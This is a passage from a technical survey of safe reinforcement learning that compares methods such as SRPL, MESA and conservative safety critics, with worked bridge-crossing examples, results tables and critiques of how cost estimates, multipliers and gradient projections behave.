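To check whether the higher return with fewer failures reflected a lucky choice of cost limit, Mani and colleagues varied the priority on safety in the hand task and a four-legged walking task, through either the cost limit or the starting value of the Lagrange multiplier. Across the settings, SRPL gave a better return for a given number of failures. It also sped up learning for two off-policy algorithms on the Safety Gym tasks. One of the algorithms, conservative safety critics, filters out risky actions and had been safe but overcautious.

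The benefit also held with sensor data that was harder to interpret. On PointGoal1, adding the safety estimate raised CPO's return from 3.78 ± 2.41 to 9.44 ± 3.86 with a depth sensor and from 2.54 ± 1.84 to 8.13 ± 4.46 with a colour camera. Mani and colleagues conclude that the safety input matters more as observations become more complex. But the gain was between 5 and 6 points with every sensor, and it was proportionally larger with the camera only because plain CPO's return was so low there. The violation rate with the camera fell from 2.0 to 1.7 per hundred steps, a 15% reduction, although the paper reports 30%.

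### Which estimate to pass on

Mani and colleagues tested whether the form of the estimate matters by giving CPO two alternatives. The first, a single number for the expected likelihood of failure under the current policy, didn't help. They suggest that CPO's safety critic already supplies the same information. The second was a full distribution over delays, trained only on runs from the current policy. It helped, but less than SRPL's distribution, which was also trained on runs from earlier policies.

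The paper offers two explanations for the difference: runs from several policies cover more of the state space, and the estimate changes less each time the policy changes. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the version with older runs also had more data to learn from. The experiment does suggest that a designer who already has a safety critic gains little by simply feeding its output to the policy.

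On the driving task, smaller bins in the distribution gave better results, and a longer horizon helped up to about 50 steps, after which performance levelled off or fell slightly.

### Reusing the estimate on a new task

Under Geibel and Wysotzki's definition of risk, a safety network could conceivably be reused on a task other than the one it was trained on. Mani and colleagues tested this with SRPL. They trained the steps-to-cost network on PointButton1 and moved it to PointGoal1, after merging the robot's lidar readings so that both tasks had inputs of the same size.

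An agent that kept the transferred steps-to-cost network frozen and trained a new policy learned faster than plain CPO and met the cost limit sooner. But an agent that trained a new steps-to-cost network on PointGoal1 performed better in the end, because the two tasks place their hazards differently. Continuing to train the transferred network gave an early drop in cost and the same final performance as training a new one. The frozen network also helped when the old policy was transferred with it, including at cost limits other than the one it had trained with. This makes sense because the number of steps to a hazard doesn't depend on how many violations the operator allows.

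The two tasks involve the same robot and similar hazards, so they show that a safety estimate can be a useful starting point for a closely related task. Reusing the estimate would be much harder if the robot moved from an office to a building site.

Mani and colleagues name two limits of the method. First, it can miss danger that comes after a long delay. For example, if a long single-track road ends in an unsafe state, the network rates the entrance as safe even though the vehicle can no longer avoid the danger. They consider such cases untypical for robots. Second, the method does not distinguish between degrees of harm.

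### A test on recorded traffic

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested SRPL on more realistic tasks, using traffic scenes from two collections of real driving data, Waymo and NuPlan, replayed in a simulator. They trained five algorithms with and without SRPL on 5,000 scenes from each collection and evaluated them on another 1,000. The five were three of the methods above, a Lagrangian method with the ordinary multiplier update (PPO-Lagrangian), and a method that penalises costs above the budget (P3O). Cost came from collisions and from leaving the road.

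| Data | Algorithm | Success rate: without → with SRPL | Average cost: without → with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 |
| Waymo | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 |
| Waymo | PID Lagrangian | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 |
| Waymo | CRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 |
| Waymo | P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 |
| NuPlan | CPO | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| NuPlan | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
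| NuPlan | PID Lagrangian | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| NuPlan | CRPO | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| NuPlan | P3O | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

The results are much less uniform than those of Mani and colleagues. Success and safety both improved in four of the ten cases, and P3O was the only algorithm that improved on both measures in both collections. With CRPO on NuPlan, SRPL made the agent less successful and less safe. CPO is the most awkward case. It benefited clearly in the original experiments, but here it became more cautious, with lower cost and fewer completed trips, even though SRPL was supposed to correct such caution. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suspect an interaction between CPO's small, restricted updates and the extra input in complex scenes, but they didn't test this.

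Many of the differences are statistically significant, but the tests compare scenes rather than the four training runs per agent, so they don't show how much retraining the agents would change the results.

SRPL looked better when the sensors were unreliable. As random noise in the lidar readings increased, plain CPO's average cost rose from about 2 to more than 10, while CPO with SRPL stayed below 3. Steering and acceleration also varied less under noise with SRPL. The test covered only Gaussian noise, which is simpler than the distortion that rain or fog causes.

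Keswani and Bhattacharyya also report better generalisation when agents trained on one collection drove in the other, but their results support this only weakly. SRPL raised the success rate in five of the ten combinations of algorithm and transfer direction, lowered it in the other five, and reduced cost in six.

### Sharing an encoder between reward and safety

SRPL keeps the safety network separate and passes only its output to the policy. A designer can instead let the reward critic and the safety critic share their first layers. These layers form an encoder E, which turns the state s into a shorter vector z = E(s). Two separate networks then compute Q_r(z, a) and Q_c(z, a). If the policy also acts on z, it can use the features the encoder learned for predicting cost.

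Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, use this design for an agent that switches connections in a power grid. The cost at each step combines the share of lines above their thermal limit with the share of nodes whose voltage is out of range. The encoder and both critics train on the joint loss

L = L_r + λL_c,

where L_r and L_c are the squared errors of the reward critic and the safety critic, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

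Failures are rare, so a safety critic that trains alone has few informative examples from which to learn how to represent the state of a grid. Rewards arrive at every step, and many of the features that predict them, such as the load on each line, also predict overloads, so learning from rewards as well could give the safety critic a better representation.

Sharing an encoder risks interference between the reward and safety losses. Suppose the encoder had a single adjustable number w, with reward loss L_r = (w − 1)² and safety loss L_c = (w + 1)². Separate encoders would reach zero loss on both. A shared encoder that minimizes L_r + λL_c settles at w = 0 when λ = 1, and each loss is 1. If λ rises to 3, w moves to −0.5, the safety loss falls to 0.25 and the reward loss rises to 2.25. A multiplier that increases after violations would therefore make the reward critic worse.

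The two losses also differ in scale. On the bridge, a 10% error in the expected return of 10 adds 1 to the squared loss, while a 10% error in the risk of 0.0975 adds about 0.0001. An encoder trained on the unweighted sum of the losses would therefore learn little about the risk. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also updates one encoder from both critics, rescales reward and cost before computing the losses.

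The grid experiments gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues took ACE, an existing agent that receives action suggestions from a language model, and replaced its learning algorithm with their two-critic version. On a grid with 36 substations, the change increased the time the agent kept the grid running from 619 steps to 684, but the overload rate rose from 1.38% to 1.50% and the voltage violation rate from 2.46% to 3.67%. On a larger grid with 118 nodes, running time rose from 190 steps to 271, the overload rate fell from 0.85% to 0.49%, and the voltage violation rate fell from 6.79% to 3.11%.

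Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety critic is more useful on the larger grid because there are far more possible actions to screen. But they count about 60,000 and 70,000 switching options on the two grids, which is a small difference. They also didn't compare a shared encoder with separate ones, so we can't tell from the results whether sharing helped or hurt.

The published settings make the results even harder to interpret. The policy receives a penalty only when the safety critic's output exceeds the tolerated level, which is 1, but that output always lies between 0 and 1. The penalty is therefore always zero, and λ never rises above its starting value. Unless the code differs from the description, the safety critic could influence the policy only through the shared encoder, and only if λ started above zero.

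Other designs give the encoder additional objectives. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* also trains it to predict the observed reward and cost, so that it keeps information about what each action led to. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) trains an encoder jointly with a safety critic and a performance critic. It also pulls the encoder's output towards a standard normal distribution to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly the same output for every input. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes FCSRL, which trains the representation to stay consistent with how states change and with whether the agent can remain safe.

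Yang, Xu and Zhang, in *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation*, take the opposite approach and separate the reward-related part of the state from the cost-related part. They work on offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from fixed recordings, and they argue that the two parts can combine in too many ways for any set of recordings to cover. Suppose the recordings contain trips to the station on dry days and trips to the harbour on icy days. A shared encoder hasn't been trained on a trip to the station on an icy day, so its output for that combination may be unreliable. If the destination and the ice have separate encoders, each encoder has been trained on its part of the combination, so the safety critic can still recognise the ice.

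## Training the policy and the safety network together

A penalty, a filter and an extra input all need a safety estimate, and most agents learn that estimate while their policy is still changing. Designers must therefore decide how fast the policy and the safety network each learn, which data each learns from, and whether to train the safety network before the main task begins.

### One full iteration

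Consider an off-policy agent with a policy π, a reward critic Q_r, a safety critic Q_c and a multiplier λ. Each critic has a target network, the delayed copy that supplies its labels. In one iteration, the agent goes through seven steps:

1. It acts with π for one or more steps. If it has a safety filter, the filter checks each action first.
2. It stores each step in the replay buffer as (s, a, r, c, s′), with a flag if the episode ended.
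3. It draws a random batch, samples a next action a′ from π in each s′, and moves Q_r(s, a) towards r + γQ_r(s′, a′). The target network supplies the last term.
4. It moves Q_c(s, a) towards c + γQ_c(s′, a′) in the same way, or towards c alone if the episode ended.
5. It holds both critics fixed and changes the policy to raise Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a) for the actions that π chooses.
6. It measures the average cost J_C of recent episodes and sets λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).
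7. It moves each target network's parameters a small way, such as 0.5%, towards those of the critic it copies.

Suppose this agent is learning about the two-step bridge without discounting. Its target network estimates the risk halfway across as 0.03, but the true risk is 0.05. The label for stepping onto the bridge is 1 after a fall and 0.03 otherwise, which averages 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 ≈ 0.079. The correct value is 0.0975, which the critic can't learn until the target network's estimate improves.

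If the critic estimates the risk at 0.06 and λ is 25, the policy update scores the bridge at 10 − 25 × 0.06 = 8.5 and the detour at 8, so it makes crossing more likely. With the correct risk, the bridge would score only 7.56. But the multiplier update doesn't depend on the critic. If the robot fell on 7 of its last 100 trips, the budget is 5% and η is 10, λ rises by 10 × (0.07 − 0.05) = 0.2. As long as the critic's estimate stays at 0.06, λ has to reach about 33 before the detour scores higher, and the measured falls will eventually raise it that far.

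An agent that took J_C from its safety critic alone would lose this check. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate J_C by taking the critic's prediction for the starting states and adding the difference between the measured cost and the critic's average prediction over the batch. They call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states. Their agent is on-policy, so its loop has a different order. It collects a batch with the current policy, updates the policy, and then fits both critics to the same batch.

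### How the parts disturb one another

The policy determines which states and actions appear in the data and what the safety critic should predict. One step before the fork, the robot's true risk is 0.0975p, where p is the rate at which it crosses the bridge. If p drops from 100% to 51%, the correct prediction drops from 0.0975 to about 0.05, even though the bridge is as slippery as before.

The critic in turn affects what the policy tries. Suppose the robot falls on two of its first four crossings, so the critic estimates the risk at 0.5. With λ = 5, the bridge scores 7.5 and the robot takes the detour. It then collects no new data about the bridge, and the estimate stays at 0.5. An estimate that is too low is easier to correct because the robot keeps crossing and collecting data, but it falls on some of those crossings.

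A multiplier can end this deadlock. While the robot avoids the bridge, its cost is under budget, so λ shrinks. Once λ is below 4, the bridge scores higher than the detour again. A safety filter with a fixed threshold of 0.1 would keep blocking the bridge.

*Safety Modulation* (2025) links the two networks even more closely. It weights the reward by a function of the safety critic's output, and its policy update includes a term for how that output changes with the policy. The agent trains both networks at the same time, so errors in either the critic's value or its slope affect the policy.

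### Separating the learning speeds

One way to limit the disturbance is to let the parts learn at very different speeds. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the critic the largest step size, the policy a smaller one and the multiplier the smallest. Their proof works through the parts from fastest to slowest:

- The policy and the multiplier barely move while the critic learns, so it converges to the correct values for them.
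- The policy can then improve as if the critic were exact and λ were constant.
- Each change in λ is so slow that the policy has already adapted to it.

The step sizes have to shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the parameters can move any distance. The sum of their squares has to be finite, so that the noise averages out. The ratio of each slower step size to the next faster one has to approach zero. For example, at update k the step sizes could be k^−0.6 for the critic, k^−0.8 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier. These step sizes separate slowly. After 100,000 updates, the critic's step size is only ten times the policy's.

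Under these conditions, Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy within the cost limit. They also assume that values and noise are bounded, and that a policy already meets the limit if no small change can lower its discounted cost. This last assumption holds at the fork, where the robot can avoid all risk by never crossing. It fails if the robot starts at the foot of the bridge and can't turn back. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final policy earns the highest reward, and it doesn't bound the number of failures during training.

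Updating the policy and λ at separate speeds doesn't prevent oscillation in the earlier bridge example either. The robot found its best policy for each λ before λ changed again, as the proof requires, and it still alternated between always and never crossing. The standard theory assumes that the policy the robot settles on changes smoothly with λ, but here it jumps at λ = 20.5.

In their experiments on six simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues didn't follow the order in their proof. The multiplier had by far the lowest learning rate (0.0000005), but the critic's rate (0.00015) was half the policy's (0.0003), and the rates stayed almost constant. Rates for different networks aren't strictly comparable, because the sizes of their gradients differ. The task was to move fast while keeping average motor torque below 25%. The agents finished within the limit on three robots and at most 1.7 percentage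 points above it on the others. These results support using a slow multiplier more than they support the full theory.

Updating the multiplier λ slowly also helps the paper's agent because its single critic is trained on the combined reward r − λc, which changes with λ. Separate reward and safety critics only need time to adapt to each new policy.

Later work keeps separate step sizes for the policy, the critic and the multiplier. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) studies how such agents behave after a finite number of updates. It assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state under any policy, which isn't true of a robot that breaks when it falls. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) also uses three separate step sizes.

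#### When the safety network should be slower

SRPL, which gives the policy a distribution over the number of steps to the next cost, needs a different update schedule, which depends on the type of algorithm. With on-policy algorithms, Mani and colleagues set the safety network's update interval to 100, so it changes more often than the policy. These updates cause few problems because the policy stays fixed while the agent collects a batch. With off-policy algorithms, the policy changes at every step, and frequent updates to the safety network made training unstable, so they raised the interval to 20,000.

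The policy here takes the safety network's output as an input, so each update to the safety network changes what that input means. With the longer interval between safety network updates, the meaning stays fixed through many policy updates, much as a target network keeps labels steady. The learning rate was also 100 to 1,000 times higher in the off-policy agents, so the safety network probably changed in a few large steps instead of many small ones.

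How fast the network should learn therefore depends on what it is used for. A critic that evaluates the current policy has to keep up with it, while a network that supplies an input should stay fixed as the policy adapts. RESPO's failure-probability network, which learns slowly, doesn't have to keep up either, because it isn't meant to evaluate the current policy.

### Choosing which policy the safety critic evaluates

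Early in training, an agent acts almost at random, so its recordings contain many failures. The safety critic needs these failures, but the recordings also contain safe actions followed by dangerous ones.

Suppose the robot can walk across each half of the bridge with a 5% risk of a fall or run with a 30% risk. If it walks the first half and runs the second, its total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 33.5%. If it walks both halves, the risk is 9.75%. A critic trained on a policy that always runs the second half would assign a 33.5% risk to walking the first half, and a filter with a 10% threshold would block that action.

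Srinivasan and colleagues address this problem in SQRL with two buffers. The larger one stores experience for training the task policy and the reward critic. After a set number of steps, the agent runs several episodes with the filtered policy and stores them in the smaller buffer, which it uses to train the safety critic. In these episodes, a careful action is more likely to be followed by other careful actions, so the label is closer to the risk the robot will face with the filter on.

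An agent with a bootstrapped critic can also reuse old data by sampling the next action from its current policy, as in step 4 of the loop. If the recording shows the robot running across the second half but the current policy would walk, the label uses the critic's value for walking. This works only if the critic has been trained on enough data about walking there. The agent can't update labels this way if they come from the recorded outcome, such as the number of steps to the next cost.

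SRPL compromises by training on a buffer of recent runs. Training only on the current policy's runs would require many more samples to cover the state space, and collecting them would be slow and unsafe.

### Pre-training the safety network

An agent that starts from scratch has to learn about danger by failing at its actual task. As *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes, the agent needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to become safe, but the more of them it produces, the less safe it has been while learning.

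With pre-training, those failures happen in a separate setting, such as SQRL's practice environment. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest practising with a human present, or learning from recorded incidents such as car accidents.

Recordings let an agent learn from failures that have already happened, but earlier methods needed recordings from the environment where the agent would work. A worn motor or a weak battery can change which actions are safe without changing what counts as a failure. Luo and colleagues designed MESA for this case. It learns a safety critic from several environments with different dynamics, then adapts the critic to a new environment using a small set of recordings.

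#### How MESA learns to adapt

The simplest way to use data from several environments is to pool it and minimise the average loss. MESA instead looks for starting parameters that give a low loss after a training step. For each environment i, it computes

ψᵢ′ = ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ),

where ψ is the critic's shared parameters, Lᵢ is its loss on that environment's data and α is the step size. It then changes ψ to reduce the sum of the losses Lᵢ(ψᵢ′). This procedure is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

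For example, suppose the critic has one parameter, ψ, and there are two environments, with losses L₁ = ψ² and L₂ = 0.25(ψ − 1)². Minimising the pooled loss gives ψ = 0.2. With α = 0.4, one training step moves ψ 80% of the way to its best value in the first environment but only 20% of the way in the second. The meta-learned starting point is therefore ψ = 0.8, close to the best value for the environment that is slower to learn. After one step in each environment, the total loss is 0.032, compared with 0.104 from the pooled starting point.

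In the second phase, MESA trains the critic and a recovery policy on the small dataset from the new environment. In the third phase, the agent learns its task with Recovery RL, which switches to the recovery policy when the predicted risk is too high. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning during this phase.

#### What MESA achieved

Luo and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated tasks: two navigation tasks, balancing a pole of unfamiliar length, and two running tasks in which a robot had lost power in one joint. They compared it with Recovery RL trained only on data from the new environment, and with a version that pooled the data from all the environments.

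MESA cut violations by up to half while doing about as well at the task. The advantage was largest for the robots with a disabled joint. On the pole task, MESA did about as well as the other methods, and on the navigation tasks the pooled version was nearly as good. Luo and colleagues suggest that changes in the dynamics hardly affected which actions were safe in navigation, so adapting quickly helped little. MESA also did better than the pooled version when joints lost only part of their power, although its training data contained only complete failures.

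However, the violation counts cover only the third phase. The recordings from the new environment also contain violations: 15 and 36 in the navigation tasks, 200 in the pole task, and about 2,400 and 11,200 in the running tasks. If a real robot had to make these recordings, those violations would belong in the total. On the task with about 2,400 violations, Luo and colleagues reduced the recordings from 40,000 steps to 10,000 with little loss of performance. With 5,000 steps or fewer, the results got worse.

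#### Is a pessimistic start useful?

The recordings in the navigation tasks came from a random policy, so MESA's critic overestimates the danger for a more careful agent. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the agent starts out cautious and the estimate becomes less pessimistic as the agent learns. They attribute the pessimism to datasets that consist largely of violations, but by their own counts, violations make up only about 3% to 28% of the training data. The behaviour of the policies that made the recordings is a more likely cause.

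Srinivasan and colleagues treat the same pessimism as a fault. The difference makes sense because MESA keeps updating its critic on the new task, while SQRL's critic doesn't change after pre-training. Even with updates, a pessimistic critic improves only if the agent sometimes takes the actions whose danger the critic has overestimated.

### When failures become rare

As training makes the policy safer, it produces fewer of the failures that the safety critic needs to learn from. Suppose the robot now takes the bridge so rarely that it falls on one trip in a thousand, and a trip lasts 20 steps. A replay buffer of a million steps then contains about 50 falls, and about one in 80 batches of 256 steps includes a fall. A network can fit this data well by predicting almost no risk anywhere.

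As records of old falls leave the buffer, the critic can also forget what it learned from them. Intrinsic Fear avoids this by drawing half of each training batch from its danger buffer.

Balanced batches make failures visible at every update, but they inflate the predicted risk. A designer can correct for this in two ways. With a classifier, the true probability is

p = qf/(qf + (1 − q)(1 − f)),

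where f is the classifier's output and q is the real share of danger states. In the earlier example, where danger states made up 5% of experience, an output of 0.67 corresponds to a true risk of about 9.7%. The other way is to weight each example's loss by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the batch. With a real share of 5%, danger states would get a weight of 0.1 and safe states a weight of 1.9. The average gradient is then the same as with ordinary sampling, but every batch contains information about failures.

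Both corrections require the current policy's failure rate, which a store of old failures can hide. Suppose the agent keeps its last 1,000 crossings and every fall it has ever had. After 10,000 crossings with a risk of 9.75%, the data contains about 975 falls and 900 safe crossings, so the apparent risk is 52%. Keeping every fall also brings back data from old, reckless policies, which SQRL's small buffer was meant to exclude.

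Freezing the critic prevents forgetting but also stops it from learning about new states or a changed policy. During pre-training, SQRL instead chooses actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold. These actions help the critic learn the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, and are more useful examples than obviously safe actions. They also cause some additional failures, so this approach suits a practice environment where failures are acceptable.

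### Conflicting reward and cost gradients

Even with good critics, the policy update has to combine two objectives. The reward gradient g_r is the direction in parameter space that raises the return fastest, and the cost gradient g_c is the direction that raises the cost fastest. Fan and colleagues define a conflict as a positive inner product of g_r and g_c, which means a small step along g_r also raises the cost.

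Suppose a walking robot's policy has two parameters, speed and steadiness, with

g_r = (3, 1) and g_c = (2, −1).

More speed raises both reward and cost, while more steadiness raises reward slightly and lowers cost. The inner product of the reward and cost gradients is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The gradients conflict because this is positive, which means that following the reward gradient also raises cost. A step of 0.01 g_r raises the return by about 0.10 and the cost by about 0.05.

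The basic remedy is to remove the part of the reward gradient that points along the cost gradient:

g_r − (g_r · g_c/‖g_c‖²)g_c = (3, 1) − (5/5)(2, −1) = (1, 2).

The robot now gains a little speed and more steadiness. The return rises by 0.05 and, for a small enough step, the cost doesn't change. A Lagrangian update, g_r − λg_c, points in the same direction at λ = 1, but λ may be far from 1 while it adjusts. At λ = 3, the update lowers the return.

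*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which concerns agents that learn from fixed recordings, projects both gradients. It removes the part of the reward gradient that opposes cost reduction and the part of the cost-reducing gradient that opposes reward, then combines the results. In the example, the projected directions are (1, 2) and (−0.5, 1.5), and their average raises the return and lowers the cost. The claim that such updates improve steadily assumes that the objectives are convex, which is rarely true of neural networks.

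*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) deals with conflict earlier, when the agent chooses which actions to try. It compares how the reward and cost estimates change with the action, not with the policy's parameters. To find a direction that improves both, it adapts the multiple gradient descent algorithm, which takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the two improving directions. For the example's gradients, that vector is (0, 1), so only steadiness increases.

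Fan and colleagues add the cost budget to the basic projection. They argue that the angle between the gradients doesn't show how much of the budget is left. Their update is

g_r⊥ − η(J_C − d)g_c/‖g_c‖,

where g_r⊥ is the projected reward gradient and η sets the strength of the second term. If the policy is over budget, this term lowers the cost. If it is under budget, the term raises the cost towards the limit. The table shows the effects of the different updates in the example, with a step size of 0.01. For the last two rows, the budget term is 0.2g_c in size.

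| Update | Direction | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient alone | (3, 1) | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Lagrangian, λ = 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | +0.075 | +0.025 |
| Lagrangian, λ = 3 | (−3, 4) | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Basic projection | (1, 2) | +0.05 | 0 |
| Average of both projections | (0.25, 1.75) | +0.025 | −0.0125 |
| Shortest weighted average | (0, 1) | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Projection with budget term, under budget | (1.4, 1.8) | +0.06 | +0.01 |
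| Projection with budget term, over budget | (0.6, 2.2) | +0.04 | −0.01 |

A theorem justifies raising the cost. If every policy that maximises reward alone exceeds the budget, the best policy within the budget uses all of it. At the fork, for example, the best robot crosses on 51% of its trips and falls on exactly 5%, the full budget. When the crossing rate is the only parameter, the two gradients point the same way, so the projection is zero and only the budget term remains. The rate then moves straight towards 51% and slows as it approaches, without the oscillation that a learned multiplier causes.

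The same term can do harm if the theorem's condition doesn't hold. Suppose the detour had a return of 11, so the best policy never crossed the bridge. The budget term would still push the robot onto the bridge until it fell on 5% of its trips, because in Fan and colleagues' proof the term drives the cost to the budget from either side. An operator who treats the budget as an upper limit rather than a target would have to switch off the term when the policy is under budget, or first check that the best unconstrained policy exceeds the budget.

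Fan and colleagues tested their method on only one benchmark task, navigating around hazards. The method earned more reward than *CRPO*'s alternating updates and ESPO, an earlier gradient-based method. It kept the cost near the limit, while the other two kept it well below. Fan and colleagues didn't compare their method with a Lagrangian or PID agent. Their proofs assume exact gradients, but the practical version estimates and rescales them.

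A simpler rule is to count the task objective only in states where no constraint is violated, and to count the safety term everywhere. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) reports better performance with this rule, although the conditions of the supporting theorem aren't guaranteed to hold. The designer still has to tune the weight on the safety term, which affects the balance between safety and task performance.

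All these remedies assume the cost gradient is correct. When failures are rare, that gradient depends mostly on the safety critic. For example, if the critic's error changed the estimate of g_c from (2, −1) to (1, −1), the projected update would be (2, 2), and a step that should leave the cost unchanged would raise it by 0.02.

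## Errors in the safety estimate and how they are corrected

A safety critic's errors can cause harm even if they average out to zero. The agent selects actions with low predicted risk, and an action can score low either because it is safe or because the critic has underestimated its danger. The more actions the agent compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose danger is underestimated.

Suppose a robot has twenty actions to choose from, each with a true risk of 0.10, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the twenty estimates is about 0.044 on average, which is below a filter threshold of 0.05 even though the action's true risk is twice that threshold. Any given action has only about a 5% chance of passing the filter, but the chance that at least one passes is about 62% with twenty actions and over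 99% with a hundred.

In a trained network, similar actions tend to have similar errors, which weakens the bias from picking the lowest estimate. If all twenty estimates had the same error, picking the lowest would add no bias. But bootstrapping can strengthen the bias, because the underestimate for the chosen action becomes part of the label for the previous state. In critics that predict a discounted probability of failure, discounting also makes danger look smaller, so the two biases add together.

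### Evidence from off-policy training

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier. During training, they compared the critic's estimates with the current policy's discounted cost, measured over 100 test episodes. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent often exceeded its limit. Off-policy agents are especially prone to this bias because their data comes from older policies, which makes the critic's errors larger for the actions the current policy prefers. When the policy selects actions with low estimated costs, larger errors lead to greater underestimation.

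An error in the safety estimate can do more damage than an error in the reward estimate. If the reward critic values the bridge at 20 and the detour at 16 when the true values are 10 and 8, it still ranks them correctly. But if the budget is a 5% fall rate and the safety critic estimates 4% when the true rate is 6%, the multiplier falls when it should rise. This happens only if the agent updates the multiplier from the critic's estimate rather than from measured falls.

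Two years later, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* still attributes the poor safety of most off-policy Lagrangian and PID agents to underestimated costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) extends this explanation to methods that solve the constrained problem without a multiplier. It adds an extra cost, based on a memory of high-cost regions, that steers the policy away before it returns to them. Intrinsic Fear used its store of danger states for a similar purpose.

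### Conservative safety critics

Another remedy is to push the risk estimates up on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, using only a binary failure signal. The loss is

α(E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)]) + ½E[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

The squared error is the usual one for a bootstrapped critic with label y. Both averages in the first term use states from the replay buffer. E_data uses the actions recorded there, and E_policy uses the actions the current policy would choose. Minimising the loss therefore raises the estimates for the policy's own actions and lowers them for the recorded ones. The weight α sets the strength of this effect. The first term is taken, with its sign reversed, from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed recordings that keeps reward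 estimates low.

If a table stored the estimates, an exact update would give

Q(s, a) = y + α(π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1),

where π_D(a|s) is the share of the recorded actions in state s that were a. Suppose a robot halfway across the bridge can walk, with a 5% risk, or run, with a 30% risk. The recordings contain equal numbers of each, but the current policy walks 80% of the time. With α = 0.05, the estimate for walking rises to 0.08 and the estimate for running falls to 0.27. The policy's average estimated risk is 0.118, compared with a true average of 0.10.

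The estimate is therefore conservative on average over the policy's actions, but it can be too low for an action that the policy now takes less often than before. This is a problem for a filter because it checks actions one at a time. The size of the upward push depends on the data. If the recorded actions match the current policy, the push is zero. If the policy chooses an action that never appears in the recordings, the push has no limit, and the estimate rises to its cap of 1.

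The agent uses the critic both to train the policy, through a Lagrange multiplier, and to filter its actions. At each step, the filter draws up to 100 actions from the policy and accepts those whose predicted risk is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F),

where χ is the allowed probability of failure and F is the measured failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is only 0.0002. If F is above χ, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. In practice, Bharadhwaj and colleagues run all 100 draws and execute the accepted action with the lowest predicted risk, or the lowest of all if none passes. Either way, the robot takes the action with the lowest estimate, so the threshold has little influence.

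This rule tends to select actions whose risk is underestimated. With the errors from the earlier example, if 100 actions each had a true risk of 0.10, the lowest estimate would average about 0.025. Raising all the estimates by the same amount wouldn't change which one is lowest. The conservative term can still help during training, because a higher cost estimate raises the multiplier sooner.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated domains:

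- a point-shaped agent that has to reach a goal without spending too long in traps
- a car with the same task
- a robot arm that pushes an upright block without toppling it
- the same arm pushing a block without leaving a marked area
- a four-legged robot that has to walk without falling, starting from a policy that can already stand.

The experiments compared agents using conservative safety critics with CPO, an unconstrained agent, an agent with a fixed penalty of 10 for each failure, and an agent with an ensemble of 20 safety critics but no conservative term. With an allowed failure probability of 3%, the agents with conservative critics had failure rates up to 50% lower than earlier methods and earned similar or higher reward. CPO and the ensemble also reached almost zero failures, but much later in training.

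Stricter limits reduced failures and slowed learning. Even with a limit of zero, the agent failed quite often at first, because the critic needs examples of failure before its estimates are accurate. Its failure rate dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found almost the same performance, which makes it harder to credit the conservative term for these results. If deliberate overestimation were the main cause of the improvement, a hundredfold change in its strength should have affected performance more.

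### What the bound on failures guarantees

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also present a theorem that limits the probability of failure after every policy update. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The KL limit δ caps how far each update can change the policy's action probabilities, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The quantity ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state.

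The experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Suppose ε_C is 0.1, which means that the update changes the predicted risk by at most ten percentage points in any state. The last term is then

0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.0001 ≈ 140.

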